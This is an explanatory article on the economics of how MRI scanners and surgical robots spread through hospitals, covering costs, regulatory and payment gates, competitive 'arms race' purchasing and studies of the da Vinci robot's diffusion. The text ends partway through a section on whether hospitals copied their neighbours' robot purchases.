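# How costly technologies spread through health systems and what that implies for AI access

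## What is a costly medical technology, and who decides whether a hospital buys it?

A costly medical technology is a device or system, such as an MRI scanner or surgical robot, on which a hospital must spend a great deal before it can treat the first patient. Health economists have studied the spread of hospital equipment, which they call diffusion, for decades, partly because proven benefit to patients often explains so little of it. Hospitals have bought machines to attract patients from rivals or to look advanced, and often because payment rules made the purchase profitable. Some places ended up with several machines, while others got one late or never. Hospitals now also buy artificial intelligence (AI) software, and many of the same hospitals, regulators and payers decide who gets it and on what evidence.

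### The MRI scanner and the surgical robot

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and radio waves to make pictures of the inside of the body. It shows soft tissue, such as the brain, clearly and without X-rays. A scan doesn't treat anything, so it helps a patient only if the picture changes what doctors do next.

A surgical robot is a tool for keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon works through small cuts with long instruments and a camera. The surgeon sits at a console near the patient and moves hand controls while watching a magnified picture. Mechanical arms at the bedside hold the instruments and reproduce the movements inside the body. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, says on its page *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* that the machine is "not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control. A few newer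 devices are somewhat more autonomous. Of the 49 machines in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, 42 work under continuous surgeon control and seven can plan or carry out some steps. The best-known model is the da Vinci, made by the Californian company Intuitive. Intuitive (2026) counted 11,106 da Vinci systems in place at the end of 2025, 12% more than a year earlier.

*Estimated Investment Need to Increase England's Capacity to Diagnose Eligibility* (Mattke, Shi and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of an MRI scanner in England at £1.89 million, plus £56,000 for building work, £90,000 for software and about £101,000 a year for maintenance. Scanners with stronger magnets cost more. *Sustainable low-field cardiovascular magnetic resonance in changing healthcare systems* gives a rule of thumb of up to €1 million per tesla, the unit of magnetic field strength (most hospital scanners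 have 1.5 or 3), and a total of €3–5 million to buy and house one machine.

Surgical robots fall in a similar price range. The French costing study *Assessing the adequacy of funding for robotic-surgery hospital stays* (2026) assumed €2 million for a da Vinci, including installation, and €180,000 a year for maintenance from the third year. Hospitals also have to keep buying instruments, because each one works for only a preset number of operations. *Are Costs of Robot-Assisted Surgery Warranted for Gynecological Procedures?* (2011) reported a limit of ten at the time and put instruments and sterile drapes at up to €1,700 per operation.

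### Why an owner wants the machine busy

A fixed cost stays the same however much a hospital uses a technology, while a marginal cost is what each additional use adds. A scanner's purchase price is fixed, and its upkeep mostly is too. *Two years of neurosurgical intraoperative MRI in Sweden* reports that servicing costs depended on time, not on the number of scans. The marginal cost is small. Mattke and colleagues estimate £46 per scan for the time of the radiographer, who runs the machine, and the radiologist, who reads the images.

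By a rough calculation from their figures, the purchase, building work and software cost about £204,000 a year when spread over ten years without interest, and maintenance raises that to £305,000. At 6,000 scans a year (20 a day for 300 days), the fixed cost is £51 per scan and the total cost is £97. At 1,500 scans a year, the total cost is £249 per scan.

The cost per patient also falls as a robot is used more. The 2011 gynaecology paper put hardware costs at €3,920 per patient for a unit with 100 robotic operations a year and €980 for one with 400. *The Availability, Cost, Limitations, Learning Curve and Future of Robotic Systems* (2023) cites a British comparison of real hospitals, in which the median cost per procedure was £8,679 at a centre with 53 cases a year and £1,587 at one with 446.

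Once the hospital has bought the machine, the money is spent whether or not patients come. Any patient whose payment exceeds the marginal cost then helps to cover the purchase, even if the payment is below the average cost. Owners therefore have a reason to look for more patients, including those for whom the case for a scan or a robotic operation is weaker. Spreading the purchase cost over more patients also favours a few busy centres over many quiet ones, as the 2023 review concludes for robotic surgery. Competing hospitals may still each prefer to own a machine.

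Intuitive placed 532 da Vinci systems in the last quarter of 2025, 150 of them on leases whose price depends on use. These leases turn part of the hospital's fixed cost into a marginal one and shift some of the risk of an idle robot to Intuitive. Intuitive benefits from heavy use under any contract because it also sells instruments and accessories, which brought in $6.0 billion in 2025, compared with $2.5 billion from the systems themselves.

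### The four gates

A regulator, a payer, a hospital and a doctor must all agree before a patient has an operation with a da Vinci surgical robot, and each applies a different test.

Clearance is a regulator's permission to sell a device. In the United States, most new devices that need FDA review take a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market (the predicate). This standard is comparative, as the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains. Only premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk devices, relies on an independent demonstration that the device is safe and effective. Many 510(k) applications need no data from patients because laboratory and performance tests can establish equivalence, according to the FDA's draft guidance *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical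 Data in Premarket Notification* (2023). *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* explains that equivalence supports only the view that a device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate. A new device may therefore do little good if its predicate does little good.

The da Vinci came to market with more evidence than the minimum. Bren (2000) reported in the FDA's magazine that 113 robotic operations for gallbladder disease or severe heartburn were comparable in safety and effectiveness to standard keyhole surgery in 132 patients. The robotic operations took 40 to 50 minutes longer, partly because the surgeons had little experience with the machine. These results gave no evidence that the robot was better than standard surgery. The FDA cleared it in July 2000, and a surgeon in Richmond, Virginia, removed a gallbladder with it the next day. The agency's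 later clearances for operations common in cancer patients, such as prostate or womb removal, rest on 30 days of follow-up. Intuitive tells patients on its gallbladder surgery page that the evaluation treated the da Vinci "as a surgical tool" and did not cover treatment of the underlying disease.

Other devices have reached the market on thin published evidence. *Regulatory approval of new medical devices* (2016) examined 218 devices described in clinical studies. Of these, 99 gained clearance or approval, 43 of them before the study was published. Most of the studies were case series, which follow treated patients without a comparison group. The sample leaves out devices with no published clinical study, so the evidence behind devices in general is probably thinner. Europe has also relied on equivalence. *Gaps in the evidence underpinning high-risk medical devices in Europe* cites a French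 Senate report that 90% of devices on the French market had gained their CE mark, the European permission to sell, through equivalence. The European Union has since tightened its rules.

The FDA defends 510(k) by arguing that review should match risk, because heavier demands on lower-risk devices would delay patients' access and draw staff away from dangerous or novel products. It adds that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices a year are subject to a recall in either of the two more serious classes. This is a fair answer to concerns about safety, but recall rates don't measure benefit. A robot that works as designed would not be recalled just because patients do no better with it than with older surgery.

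A **payer** is the organisation that pays the hospital, such as a private insurer, a national health service or a public programme like US Medicare, which mainly covers older people. It decides whether to cover a treatment and at what price. Payers can ask for trials before they cover something new, and they often do for expensive drugs. They have little occasion to do so for a surgical robot, because they already cover operations such as gallbladder or prostate removal and the robot is another way of doing them. So they influence the purchase through the price they set, not through a demand for evidence. If they pay no more for the robotic version, the hospital has to find the extra money.

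Hospital managers and boards decide whether to buy, weighing the price, the number of patients they expect, requests from their surgeons and the equipment of nearby rivals. They can ask for evidence of better outcomes, but outside rules generally don't require them to. In some US states the hospital also needs a certificate of need, a state permit for certain large investments, which depends chiefly on whether the area needs another machine. The hospital also decides which surgeons may use the surgical robot. The FDA doesn't supervise or accredit their training, and the robot's maker, Intuitive, trains surgeons but doesn't certify them.

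**The doctor** makes the last decision, which is whether to use the device on a patient. The FDA generally does not regulate the practice of medicine, so a surgeon may use a cleared device even where the evidence is weak. For example, the agency has not authorised any surgical robot specifically for preventing or treating cancer and considers the effects on survival and recurrence unestablished, yet it knows that surgeons continue to use robots on patients with cancer. The decision rests on whatever evidence the doctor finds persuasive, including personal experience, and on the patient's consent.

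The da Vinci passed all four gates without a trial that showed an outcome benefit, meaning better survival, better function, fewer complications or another improvement that matters to patients. The earliest randomised trial identified in *Time-series and thematic analyses of clinical utilities and operational issues* came out in October 2004, more than four years after hospitals became free to buy the robot. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which treatment.

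### How hospitals earn their money

What a hospital receives for using a technology depends on the form of payment, and there are three main forms. Under a *fixed sum per admission*, the payer groups similar hospital stays and pays the same amount for every stay in a group. US Medicare pays for most hospital stays this way, and French hospitals receive the same kind of tariff. A robot brings in nothing extra unless it shortens the stay or attracts patients. The French study added €704 per operation for buying and maintaining the robot, at 500 operations a year, and counted €1,000 in savings for each day a stay was shorter than the national average. At one US hospital, cited in *Robotic Surgery may Not "Make the Cut" in Pediatrics* (2015), robotic prostate removals lost an average of $4,013 each, while open operations made $1,325. This average does not show whether one more robotic operation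 would lose money. If it included a share of the robot's purchase price, which the hospital had already spent, one more operation would have added less than $4,013 to the hospital's losses.

Under a *fee for each service*, the payer pays separately for every scan or procedure. With a marginal cost of £46 and a fee of £150, each scan would leave £104 towards the cost of the scanner, so the owner would have a financial incentive to scan more.

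Under a *fixed budget*, by contrast, the hospital receives one sum for the year, so each scan uses up money and a new scanner competes with nurses and beds for what is left. Hospitals in such a system tend to buy late and let queues form. England, whose health service has a budget set by the government, had 6.3 MRI scanners per million people in the comparison by Mattke and colleagues, against 40.4 in the United States and 55.2 in Japan. Budgets cannot be the whole explanation, because Italy spent as small a share of its national income on health buildings and equipment as the United Kingdom did, yet had 30.2 scanners per million.

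Many hospitals receive more than one form of payment, so the same scanner can earn a hospital money when used on outpatients but cost it money when used on inpatients. Payers have only partly fitted AI software into these arrangements.

### Diffusion and the S-curve

A graph of the share of hospitals that own a new technology, year by year, often looks like a stretched letter S. A few hospitals buy early, then many buy within a short time, and the curve flattens when few possible buyers remain. The sociologist Everett Rogers made the pattern widely known in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). In the simplest mathematical version, the share of owners *F* grows at the rate

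*dF/dt = r · F · (1 − F)*

where *r* sets the overall speed. Growth needs both owners to copy (*F*) and hospitals still without the machine (1 − *F*). At 10% ownership the rate is 0.09*r*; at 50% it peaks at 0.25*r*; at 90% it is back to 0.09*r*.

The equation does not explain why hospitals copy one another. They may have seen good results elsewhere, or they may fear losing patients to a nearby hospital. Both motives can produce the same S-shaped curve, so the curve's shape is not evidence that a technology works. The level at which the curve flattens also varies widely, as the scanner counts for England and Japan show.

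Estimates of how fast a technology spreads also depend on what is counted. In 2025 the number of da Vinci systems grew by 12% and the number of operations done with them by about 18%, which suggests that the average robot was used more often. Counting only the machines would have understated the spread.

### Three meanings of "access"

People who say that a community has access to a technology may mean that a machine is nearby, that patients get treatment with it, or that it improves their health. Patients may live near a machine but not get treatment with it, or get treatment that doesn't improve their health.

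Patients may live near a machine that does not work. *Low field, high impact* (2025) describes MRI scanners that reach hospitals in poorer countries with a short support package. When the service contract ends, the hospital cannot afford the maintenance, and the scanner sits idle in what the paper calls a "medical equipment graveyard". Even when a machine works, patients may face a long wait earlier in their care. Mattke and colleagues modelled what would happen in England if a new treatment for early Alzheimer's disease became available without further investment. Patients would wait 56 months on average to see a specialist in 2023, and more than 120 months by 2027. The later wait for the test that confirms the disease, by a PET scan or a sample of spinal fluid, would stay at around one month because most patients would still be waiting for a specialist, so an extra PET scanner would have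 brought treatment forward for hardly anyone.

Better health is the hardest of the three to establish. Scanners per million people and distance to the nearest surgical robot measure only whether a machine is nearby, while rates of scans and operations measure treatment. To find out whether a technology makes people healthier, researchers have to compare similar patients who did and did not receive it, preferably in a randomised trial. Without such a comparison, a map of robots cannot show who is worse off, because living 200 kilometres from the nearest one harms a patient's health only if robotic surgery has better results than the surgery available locally.

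## Why would hospitals buy a machine that does not improve care?

A hospital can profit from a machine that does not improve patients' health if the machine attracts enough extra patients. Economists call it a medical arms race when neighbouring hospitals match each other's purchases to win patients, beyond what patients' health justifies. The term was already in use when *The impact of hospital market structure on patient volume* (Robinson and Luft, 1985) set out a theory of how these races work and tested it on thousands of US hospitals.

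### Competing on what people can see

In most markets buyers can judge what they are getting and must pay for it, so a firm that adds an expensive and useless feature loses customers to a cheaper rival. Neither condition holds well for hospitals. Patients can rarely judge the quality of surgery beforehand, and often cannot afterwards, because they do not know how they would have fared elsewhere. *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe* lists this lack of knowledge among the reasons the usual argument for competition may not apply to health care. Insured patients also often pay about the same at a cheap hospital as at an expensive one, so a hospital wins few patients by keeping its costs down.

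Hospitals compete for patients by offering things people can see. A new scanner is easy to advertise, whereas a low surgical infection rate is harder to achieve and to show.

Robinson and Luft put doctors at the centre of this competition. Most patients in US hospitals at the time came through independent doctors, who used the hospital's operating rooms and equipment but billed patients separately, so they gained from a new machine while paying almost nothing for it. Where several hospitals were close together, a doctor could also threaten to take patients elsewhere. Kessler and McClellan (1999), in *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?*, give several reasons why a doctor might prefer the better-equipped hospital. It may save the doctor unpaid work or allow more billing. It may also be better for the patient when the doctor is unsure what care will be needed.

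Hospitals could afford the race because of how they were paid. Under the older American system, insurers reimbursed hospitals for their costs or charges, so a hospital could recover the price of a machine it rarely used. Robinson and Luft limited their hypothesis to that system, which Medicare had begun to replace with fixed payments per admission.

The theory also depends on patients or their doctors treating visible equipment as a sign of good care, which they cannot observe directly. Surveys give this some support. In *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery* (Watkins, Skaggs and Mikhail, 2026), 65% of 116 spine patients thought robotic surgery was more accurate and 63% thought it was less invasive. In *Public Perception of Robot-Assisted Spine Surgery*, people who had watched a live demonstration preferred a hospital with the robot to one without. In an Irish survey, *Patient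 Perceptions of Robotic-Assisted Hip and Knee Arthroplasty Among Orthopaedic Outpatient Attendees*, 10 of the 45 patients who had heard of robotic surgery were willing to change surgeon, compared with 3 of the 71 who had not.

Other patients distrust the machine. In *Knowledge, Attitude, Awareness, and Future Expectations of Robotic Surgery*, 21% of 304 patients would have preferred a robotic operation, 36% would not, and the rest were unsure. Yet 36% thought surgeons trained on robots were more skilled, and 20% thought them less skilled. A robot may therefore improve a hospital's reputation even among people who would rather not have it used on them. All of these surveys record what people say, and most are small, so data on where patients actually go are stronger evidence.

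### A game with two hospitals

An invented example shows how two sensible hospitals can both end up worse off. Hospitals A and B each treat 200 patients a year for a condition and earn $8,000 per patient after the marginal cost of treatment. A new machine costs $600,000 a year. It does not improve anyone's health, but a hospital that has it takes 100 patients from a rival that does not. If both have it, each treats 200 patients again.

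| | B does not buy | B buys |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not buy** | A earns $1.6 million, B earns $1.6 million | A earns $0.8 million, B earns $1.8 million |
| **A buys** | A earns $1.8 million, B earns $0.8 million | A earns $1.0 million, B earns $1.0 million |

If hospital B has no machine, hospital A earns $1.6 million without one and $1.8 million with one. If B has a machine, A earns $0.8 million without one and $1.0 million with one. A gains $200,000 by buying in either case, and B faces the same choice. Both buy, and each earns $1.0 million, which is $600,000 less than if neither had bought.

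In symbols, let *m* be the earnings per patient, *s* the number of patients that a machine takes from a rival without one, and *F* the yearly cost of the machine. Buying changes a hospital's earnings by

*m · s − F*

whatever the rival does. Here that is $8,000 × 100 − $600,000 = $200,000. The race begins whenever *m · s* is larger than *F*, which in this example takes more than 75 patients. Once both hospitals have bought, the patients they took from each other cancel out and each is left paying *F*. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Neither hospital can escape alone, because the one that gives up its machine loses a further $200,000.

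If the two hospitals shared one machine, each would pay $300,000 instead of $600,000. Robinson and Luft thought some cooperation to avoid duplicating specialised services might be good for society. But competition authorities have reason to distrust agreements between rivals, because rivals can also use them to raise prices.

A payer could also stop this race. If insurers bargained the hospitals' earnings down to $5,000 a patient, 100 extra patients would bring in $500,000, which is less than the machine costs, so neither hospital would buy one.

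Real hospitals are less alike than A and B. The Strategic Management Society's *Focus on customers not competitors when responding to first movers* describes research by Shirish Sundaresan, Andrew Boysen and Atul Nerkar on surgical robots in US hospitals. After a competitor bought a robot, hospitals that treated easier cases tended to buy one sooner, while those that treated harder cases tended to hold back.

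### Business stealing and market expansion

In the example, every extra patient came from the other hospital. Economists call this business stealing. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) analyses it in markets where a firm must pay a fixed cost to enter. When a newcomer takes sales from existing firms, entry is worth more to the newcomer than to society, and such markets tend to attract too many firms when the products are much the same. Hospital A counts the $800,000 it earns on B's former patients as a gain, but for society it is a transfer from B, and the only real change is the $600,000 spent on the machine.

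A machine may also expand the market by bringing in patients who would otherwise not have had the procedure anywhere in the area. Suppose each purchase adds 80 such patients. When both hospitals buy, each treats 280 patients and earns $2.24 million, or $1.64 million after paying for the machine. Each is $40,000 better off than if neither had bought.

Society may not be better off, because the hospitals' earnings come from insurance premiums and taxes. The two machines cost $1.2 million a year and led to 160 extra treatments, so each extra treatment costs $7,500 plus its marginal cost. If the 400 original patients do no better than before, the purchases are worthwhile only if the average benefit to the 160 new patients is worth more than that total. If the new patients would have been just as well without the procedure, the money was wasted and they took the risks of treatment for no benefit.

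Researchers can separate business stealing from market expansion by counting patients at both the hospital and the area level. If only hospital A bought the machine, for example, its records might show 180 extra patients while records for the whole area showed 80, because the other 100 came from hospital B. Horn, Sacarny and Zhou (*Technology Adoption and Market Allocation*, 2021) made this comparison for prostate cancer surgery and found both effects after hospitals bought robots.

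Horn and colleagues caution against treating business stealing as pure waste. Patients gain if they move to a hospital that treats them better, and the hospitals that bought robots were larger and more often taught medical students, both of which tend to be associated with better results. Patients lose if the machine draws them to a hospital that performs few such operations, because surgeons are widely believed to get better results with experience. Market expansion can also be good or bad for patients. In an ordinary market, more sales suggest that more buyers are getting something they value, but insured patients may accept a treatment they would never have bought at full price, or overestimate what the technology can do for them.

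### Profit, prestige and clinical need

Hospitals may buy for reasons other than profit. Researchers tested three common explanations for why a hospital would buy an early MRI scanner: it expects to earn more, wants to be a technological leader, or needs the scanner to treat its patients well. They surveyed US hospitals by telephone, including some that had a scanner by the end of 1988 and some that did not, and analysed 507 of them. They used Cox regression, which estimates how each characteristic of a hospital affects its chance of buying at a given time.

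Each explanation alone accounted for about as much of the variation in purchases as the others. Technological leadership came out slightly ahead when the researchers weighed explanatory power against simplicity. A model that combined all three did better statistically but explained little more. Its main influences were the importance a hospital attached to technological leadership, its clinical requirements and the change in revenue it associated with having a scanner.

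These results are evidence against the idea that hospitals buy only for money or only for show. They are weaker evidence about which motive mattered most, because managers were describing their own hospitals, and some who had already bought a scanner may have given the reasons that sounded best. The motives also overlap, since a reputation for leadership attracts patients and patients bring revenue. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* attributes most of competition's effect on when hospitals bought MRI scanners to business stealing, but a manager could also have correctly described the same purchase as a matter of leadership.

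Prestige also seems to matter in public hospitals. *Explaining the adoption and use of computed tomography* found more CT and MRI scanners in public hospitals that had transplant programmes, which it treats as a mark of prestige and quality. But transplant patients need a lot of imaging, so clinical need may explain part of the link.

### Is hospital competition wasteful?

If the arms race theory is right, care should cost more where hospitals have more rivals. Robinson and Luft tested this with 1972 data on 5,013 US hospitals. They counted each hospital's neighbours within 15 miles, because they reasoned that doctors would not want to visit patients every day in hospitals farther away. After adjusting for hospital size, teaching status, ownership and local incomes, they found that costs per admission and per day were about 6% higher in hospitals with one neighbour than in those with none,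 9% higher with two to four, 16–17% higher with five to ten and 20–21% higher with more than ten.

Sicker patients in city hospitals do not seem to explain the gap, which hardly changed when Robinson and Luft accounted for 17 diagnoses and operations at the 1,084 hospitals for which they had that data. The pattern persisted ten years later. In *Competition and the cost of hospital care, 1972 to 1982* (1987), they examined 5,732 hospitals and found that costs per admission were 26% higher in the most competitive markets.

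This is good evidence that competition did not hold down hospital costs under the old payment system. It is weaker evidence for an arms race, because the 1985 study measured neither patients' health nor how much of the extra cost went to equipment. The study also found higher costs where doctors were plentiful, although Robinson and Luft had expected hospitals in those areas to resist doctors' demands more easily and so keep costs down.

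In *Is Hospital Competition Wasteful?*, Dranove, Shanley and Simon (1992) examined which specialised services California hospitals offered. A large city has more hospitals than a small town, but it also has more patients, who can support more machines even if no hospital cares what its rivals do. Dranove and colleagues predicted the supply of services from the size of the local market and found minimal support for the arms race. They also found substantial economies of scale in many services, and warned that researchers who misjudge the size of the market will overestimate the effect of competition. Bokhari (2008), in *Managed Care Competition and the Adoption of Hospital Technology*, describes the arms race effect they found as "economically small", but also cites earlier work in which hospitals were more likely to offer some specialised services if others nearby did.

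None of this work could settle whether competition was wasteful, since higher spending might have improved health. Kessler and McClellan measured both among older Medicare patients outside rural areas who had a heart attack between 1985 and 1994. They calculated how concentrated each market was from the hospitals patients were predicted to choose, based on distance and other characteristics. Patients' actual choices could mislead, because a good hospital draws patients from far away, which makes its market look large and competitive, and competition then seems to cause its high costs. The measure adds up the squares of the hospitals' market shares, so a single hospital scores 1 and four equal ones score 0.25. The average score was 0.635 for the quarter of patients in the least competitive markets, as if one or two equal-sized hospitals shared the market, and 0.177 for the quarter in the most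 competitive, as if five or six did. Kessler and McClellan then compared how spending and health changed as competition changed within the same small areas over time.

The findings on hospital competition were ambiguous for the 1980s. Treatment cost more in the most competitive areas, but patients there may have been somewhat more likely to survive. From 1991, competition looked better on both cost and survival. Spending was 8% higher in the least competitive areas than in the most competitive, and mortality was 1.46 percentage points higher, or about one extra death for every 68 patients.

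Kessler and McClellan attribute part of the change to health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that contract with selected hospitals and steer their members there. Because these insurers can send members elsewhere, hospitals have a reason to compete on price again. Competition raised spending in states where few people belonged to HMOs, but lowered spending and deaths in states where many did.

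The result is a limited test of the arms race. When Kessler and McClellan used the conventional measure of competition, competitive areas had higher costs throughout the period, although they also had lower mortality. The conclusion about cost therefore depends on accepting their method, which has a sound rationale. Heart attacks are also emergencies in which few patients compare hospitals' equipment, so competition might work differently for planned operations such as prostate removal. Moreover, patients in areas with more hospital beds per heart attack patient received costlier treatment and were more likely to die, so spare capacity may not be useful even if competition between hospitals is.

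Insurers do not always restrain hospitals either. Bokhari studied the spread of cardiac catheterisation laboratories, where doctors examine and treat the heart through thin tubes, in US hospitals from 1985 to 1995. Hospitals were less likely to open one as HMOs' share of patients grew. But where few neighbouring hospitals had a laboratory, they were more likely to open one as the number of competing HMOs grew, possibly because each HMO wanted to offer its members well-equipped hospitals. The average number of HMOs per market rose from 4.6 to 9.9 over the decade. The Incidental Economist's *Hospital competition and the medical arms race*, a blog post, cites interview research that pointed to a revival of the arms race in the 2000s, after its retreat in the 1990s.

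The role of price is clearer where patients pay part of it. *Diffusing Innovations Under Market Competition* (Jin, Lien and Tao, 2025) studied stents, mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed artery, in Taipei. Taiwan's public insurer paid enough to cover a basic metal stent, and patients who wanted a newer one that releases a drug paid the difference. They could compare prices on the insurer's website. When the study simulated more competing hospitals, prices and profits fell, which weakened the hospitals' reason to adopt the newest models. This is close to the reverse of an arms race, and it suggests that the arms-race theory depends on patients not seeing the price.

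In Germany, too, hospitals did not copy their neighbours. *Adoption of large-scale medical equipment*, which covers 2010 to 2017, found that a hospital was 0.2 percentage points less likely to have an MRI scanner for each additional hospital within 45 minutes that had one. The associations for CT and PET scanners were also slightly negative. These associations are tiny, but an arms race between hospitals would make them positive.

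Recent studies disagree on whether competition between hospitals helps patients. *Association of Hospital Market Competition with Outcomes of Complex Cancer Surgery* found that more competition went with higher Medicare spending and fewer patients who recovered without problems. *Association between hospital competition and quality of prostate cancer care* found that less competition went with higher spending and more long-term deaths. Both compare places that differ in many ways besides competition, and in the complex surgery study the hospitals facing the most competition treated more patients with several illnesses. *Fragmentation in health system financing* offers a partial explanation for why findings differ between countries. Competition tends to improve quality where hospitals do not compete on price, but the evidence is more ambiguous where the market sets prices. A hospital with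 a fixed price can attract patients only by seeming better. Whether it does so by improving care or by buying impressive equipment depends on which one patients and their doctors can recognise.

The evidence therefore suggests that hospitals are most likely to match their rivals' purchases when the payer covers the cost and patients do not see the price. The broader claim that hospital competition is wasteful is too strong.

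### Buying early as a bet

A hospital that buys a machine before its benefit is proven may be making a reasonable bet. Machines improve and staff need practice, so an early buyer may be ready when the technology becomes useful. *Adoption of telemedicine* reports that CT and MRI scanners spread so fast in their first four years in the United States that manufacturers could not at first meet demand, and attributes this to large gains in diagnostic ability and safety over older imaging. Those early buyers were right that the images were better, though better images alone do not mean better outcomes for patients.

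Stents are a stronger case for adopting early. In 20–30% of patients with basic metal stents, the artery narrowed again as scar tissue grew. The first drug-releasing stents reduced this problem but slightly raised the risk of dangerous blood clots, and later versions kept the benefit with a lower risk. In a trial of 1,334 patients cited by Jin and colleagues, the treated stretch of artery failed within a year in 6.2% of patients with a third-generation stent and 9.6% of those with a second-generation one. Jin and colleagues estimate that upgrading a brand costs a hospital much less than adopting a new one. A hospital that started early could therefore follow the improvements cheaply.

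These technologies succeeded, and the ones that failed are easier to forget. A hospital can also wait, watch other hospitals' results and buy the improved version, so buying early has to be worth more than waiting. Suppose a hospital spends $600,000 a year on a machine for three years before good evidence arrives, and the machine has a one in four chance of proving useful. A hospital that waited would get the later benefits too, so buying early gains only the three-year head start. To justify the $1.8 million spent, on average, that head start must be worth more than $7.2 million if the machine succeeds.

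Buying a machine to learn how to improve it makes the most sense for a few hospitals that treat many patients and publish their results. It makes less sense for the next hospital in the same city, which pays the full cost again and adds little to what the first will learn. A hospital in an arms race for patients has a reason to buy even if the technology never improves, because revenue from the patients it takes from its rival covers the machine's cost from the first year.

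## Why did surgical robots spread so fast?

The da Vinci surgical robot is a useful test of the arms-race theory because hospitals bought it quickly even though Medicare paid them nothing extra for using it. By 2015, 15 years after the robot's clearance, more than half of the US hospitals that treat cancer had one, according to Horn and colleagues. At about $2 million, the purchase did not require a certificate of need in most states. The robot's maker, Intuitive, also had little competition. Its one major rival, Computer Motion, introduced the ZEUS robot in 2001, but the two firms merged in 2003 after a patent dispute and ZEUS left the market.

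Surgical robots spread first in prostate surgery. The prostate is hard to reach with standard keyhole instruments, so most surgeons had removed it through an open cut. The da Vinci robot made keyhole removal easier, and by 2008 open surgery was no longer the main method in the United States.

The number of da Vinci systems worldwide doubled from 5,582 in the six years to the end of 2025 (YCharts, *Intuitive Surgical Inc (ISRG)*). Intuitive (2026) counted 11,710 on June 30, 2026. The company placed another 546 from July to September, according to its filing, as reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuitive Surgical Q3 2026* (2026).

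Surgeons did about 3,153,000 da Vinci operations in 2025, according to Intuitive (2026). MarketBeat reported from the company's earnings call that more than 2 million of them were in the United States. The worldwide total works out to about 300 operations per machine, or slightly more than one per working day. Intuitive placed 1,721 systems during the year, but the total in place rose by only 1,204, so about 500 of the new machines probably replaced older ones.

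### What a hospital gained by buying a robot

Horn and colleagues provide the best evidence on how buying a robot changed the number of patients a hospital treated. They used Medicare records to count prostate removals in men aged 65 and over at 2,261 US hospitals from 1998 to 2015. Of these, 1,093 bought a robot by 2012 and 1,168 did not. The researchers took the purchase dates from American Hospital Association surveys and archived copies of Intuitive's website.

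The buyers were busier than the other hospitals and larger, averaging 414 beds compared with 186, so a simple comparison of the two groups would mislead. Horn and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much each group changed. Suppose buyers went from 10 operations a year to 15, while the other hospitals went from 10 to 8. The buyers' volume is 1.5 times what it was and the others' is 0.8 times, so the estimated effect is 1.5 ÷ 0.8 = 1.875, an increase of about 88%.

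This method assumes that, without the robot, volumes in both groups would have changed by the same proportion. Nobody can check this directly, but the two groups had similar trends in the years before the buyers got their robots, which makes the assumption more plausible.

Prostate removals rose by 69 log points after a hospital bought a robot. A log point is one hundredth of a difference in natural logarithms. For small changes it is almost the same as a percentage, but for a larger change of *L* log points the percentage is

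*100 × (e^(L/100) − 1)*

so 69 log points is an increase of about 99%. Buying a robot roughly doubled the number of prostate removals. The absolute numbers are small, because the average hospital in the sample did only 9.5 a year on Medicare patients and gained 7.6. The gain also took time to build up. Admissions for prostate cancer, with or without surgery, rose by about 19% in the year of purchase and by about 108% from the third year on.

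Horn and colleagues then repeated the analysis for 306 regions within which patients usually stay for specialist care. If every hospital in a region bought a robot, prostate removals there would rise by 34 log points, or about 40%. The gap between this and the 99% increase for individual hospitals is the evidence for business stealing, in which hospitals with robots draw patients from their competitors.

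If two equal hospitals in a region each remove 100 prostates a year and only one buys a robot, these estimates imply that its volume rises to about 199. The region's total rises from 200 to only about 237, so roughly 37 of the buyer's 99 extra patients are men who would otherwise not have had surgery, and 62 come from the other hospital. If the second hospital also buys a robot, the regional total reaches about 281, or 140 each, so the first buyer keeps less than half of its gain. Horn and colleagues also estimated that a hospital's volume fell by about 18% when the rest of its market had robots, though that estimate is only just distinguishable from zero.

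The market expansion happened while prostate surgery was declining. Medicare patients had 32% fewer prostate removals in 2015 than in 1998, as doctors increasingly monitored slow-growing cancers instead of operating. The robots therefore slowed this decline.

The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. When Horn and colleagues allowed each hospital its own long-term trend, the estimated increase at the buying hospital fell from 69 log points to 43, which is an increase of about 54%. It fell by the same amount when they compared only early buyers with later ones. The regional estimate fell less, from 34 log points to 29, when they allowed each region its own trend. Business stealing may therefore account for a smaller share of the gain than the main estimates suggest. The data leave out men under 65 and those in Medicare's private managed plans.

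The extra patients were about four years younger than the hospitals' existing prostate surgery patients and had fewer chronic illnesses, and the regional data show no detectable increase among men aged 75 and over. This rules out one kind of waste, which is operating on frail old men whom surgeons would once have turned away. But Medicare's records do not show how advanced each cancer was, and a younger man with an early, slow-growing cancer may gain little from an operation that can leave him incontinent or impotent.

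Medicare paid the hospital and the surgeon the same for a keyhole operation with or without a robot, although the robot raised the hospital's costs by about 13%. Most patients paid little either way, and trials had not shown clear benefits from using the robot. Horn and colleagues conclude that patients, or the doctors who refer them, prefer robotic surgery or treat the robot as a signal of quality.

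The payment rules make signalling a good explanation, but they don't prove it. Many men could choose between open surgery and a robotic operation through small cuts, and they may have wanted the small cuts for their own sake. A hospital may also have hired a new prostate surgeon when it bought the robot, and some of the new patients may have come for the surgeon.

### Did hospitals copy their neighbours?

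If some of the patients a robot brings in come from rival hospitals, hospitals near an owner should be more likely to buy one. Li, Gail and colleagues tested this in *Are hospitals “keeping up with the Joneses”?*, using data on 554 hospitals that performed prostate removals in seven US states. By the end of 2008, 134 of them had a robot. The team modelled each hospital's chance of buying one over time, adjusting for size, teaching status, number of operations and whether it was in a city.

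A hospital's odds of buying a robot were 1.71 times as high if its nearest neighbour already had one. Odds are the chance of buying divided by the chance of not buying, so a hospital with a 20% chance of buying would have about a 30% chance if its neighbour had a robot. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.07 to 2.72, so the data are compatible with a very small effect or a large one.

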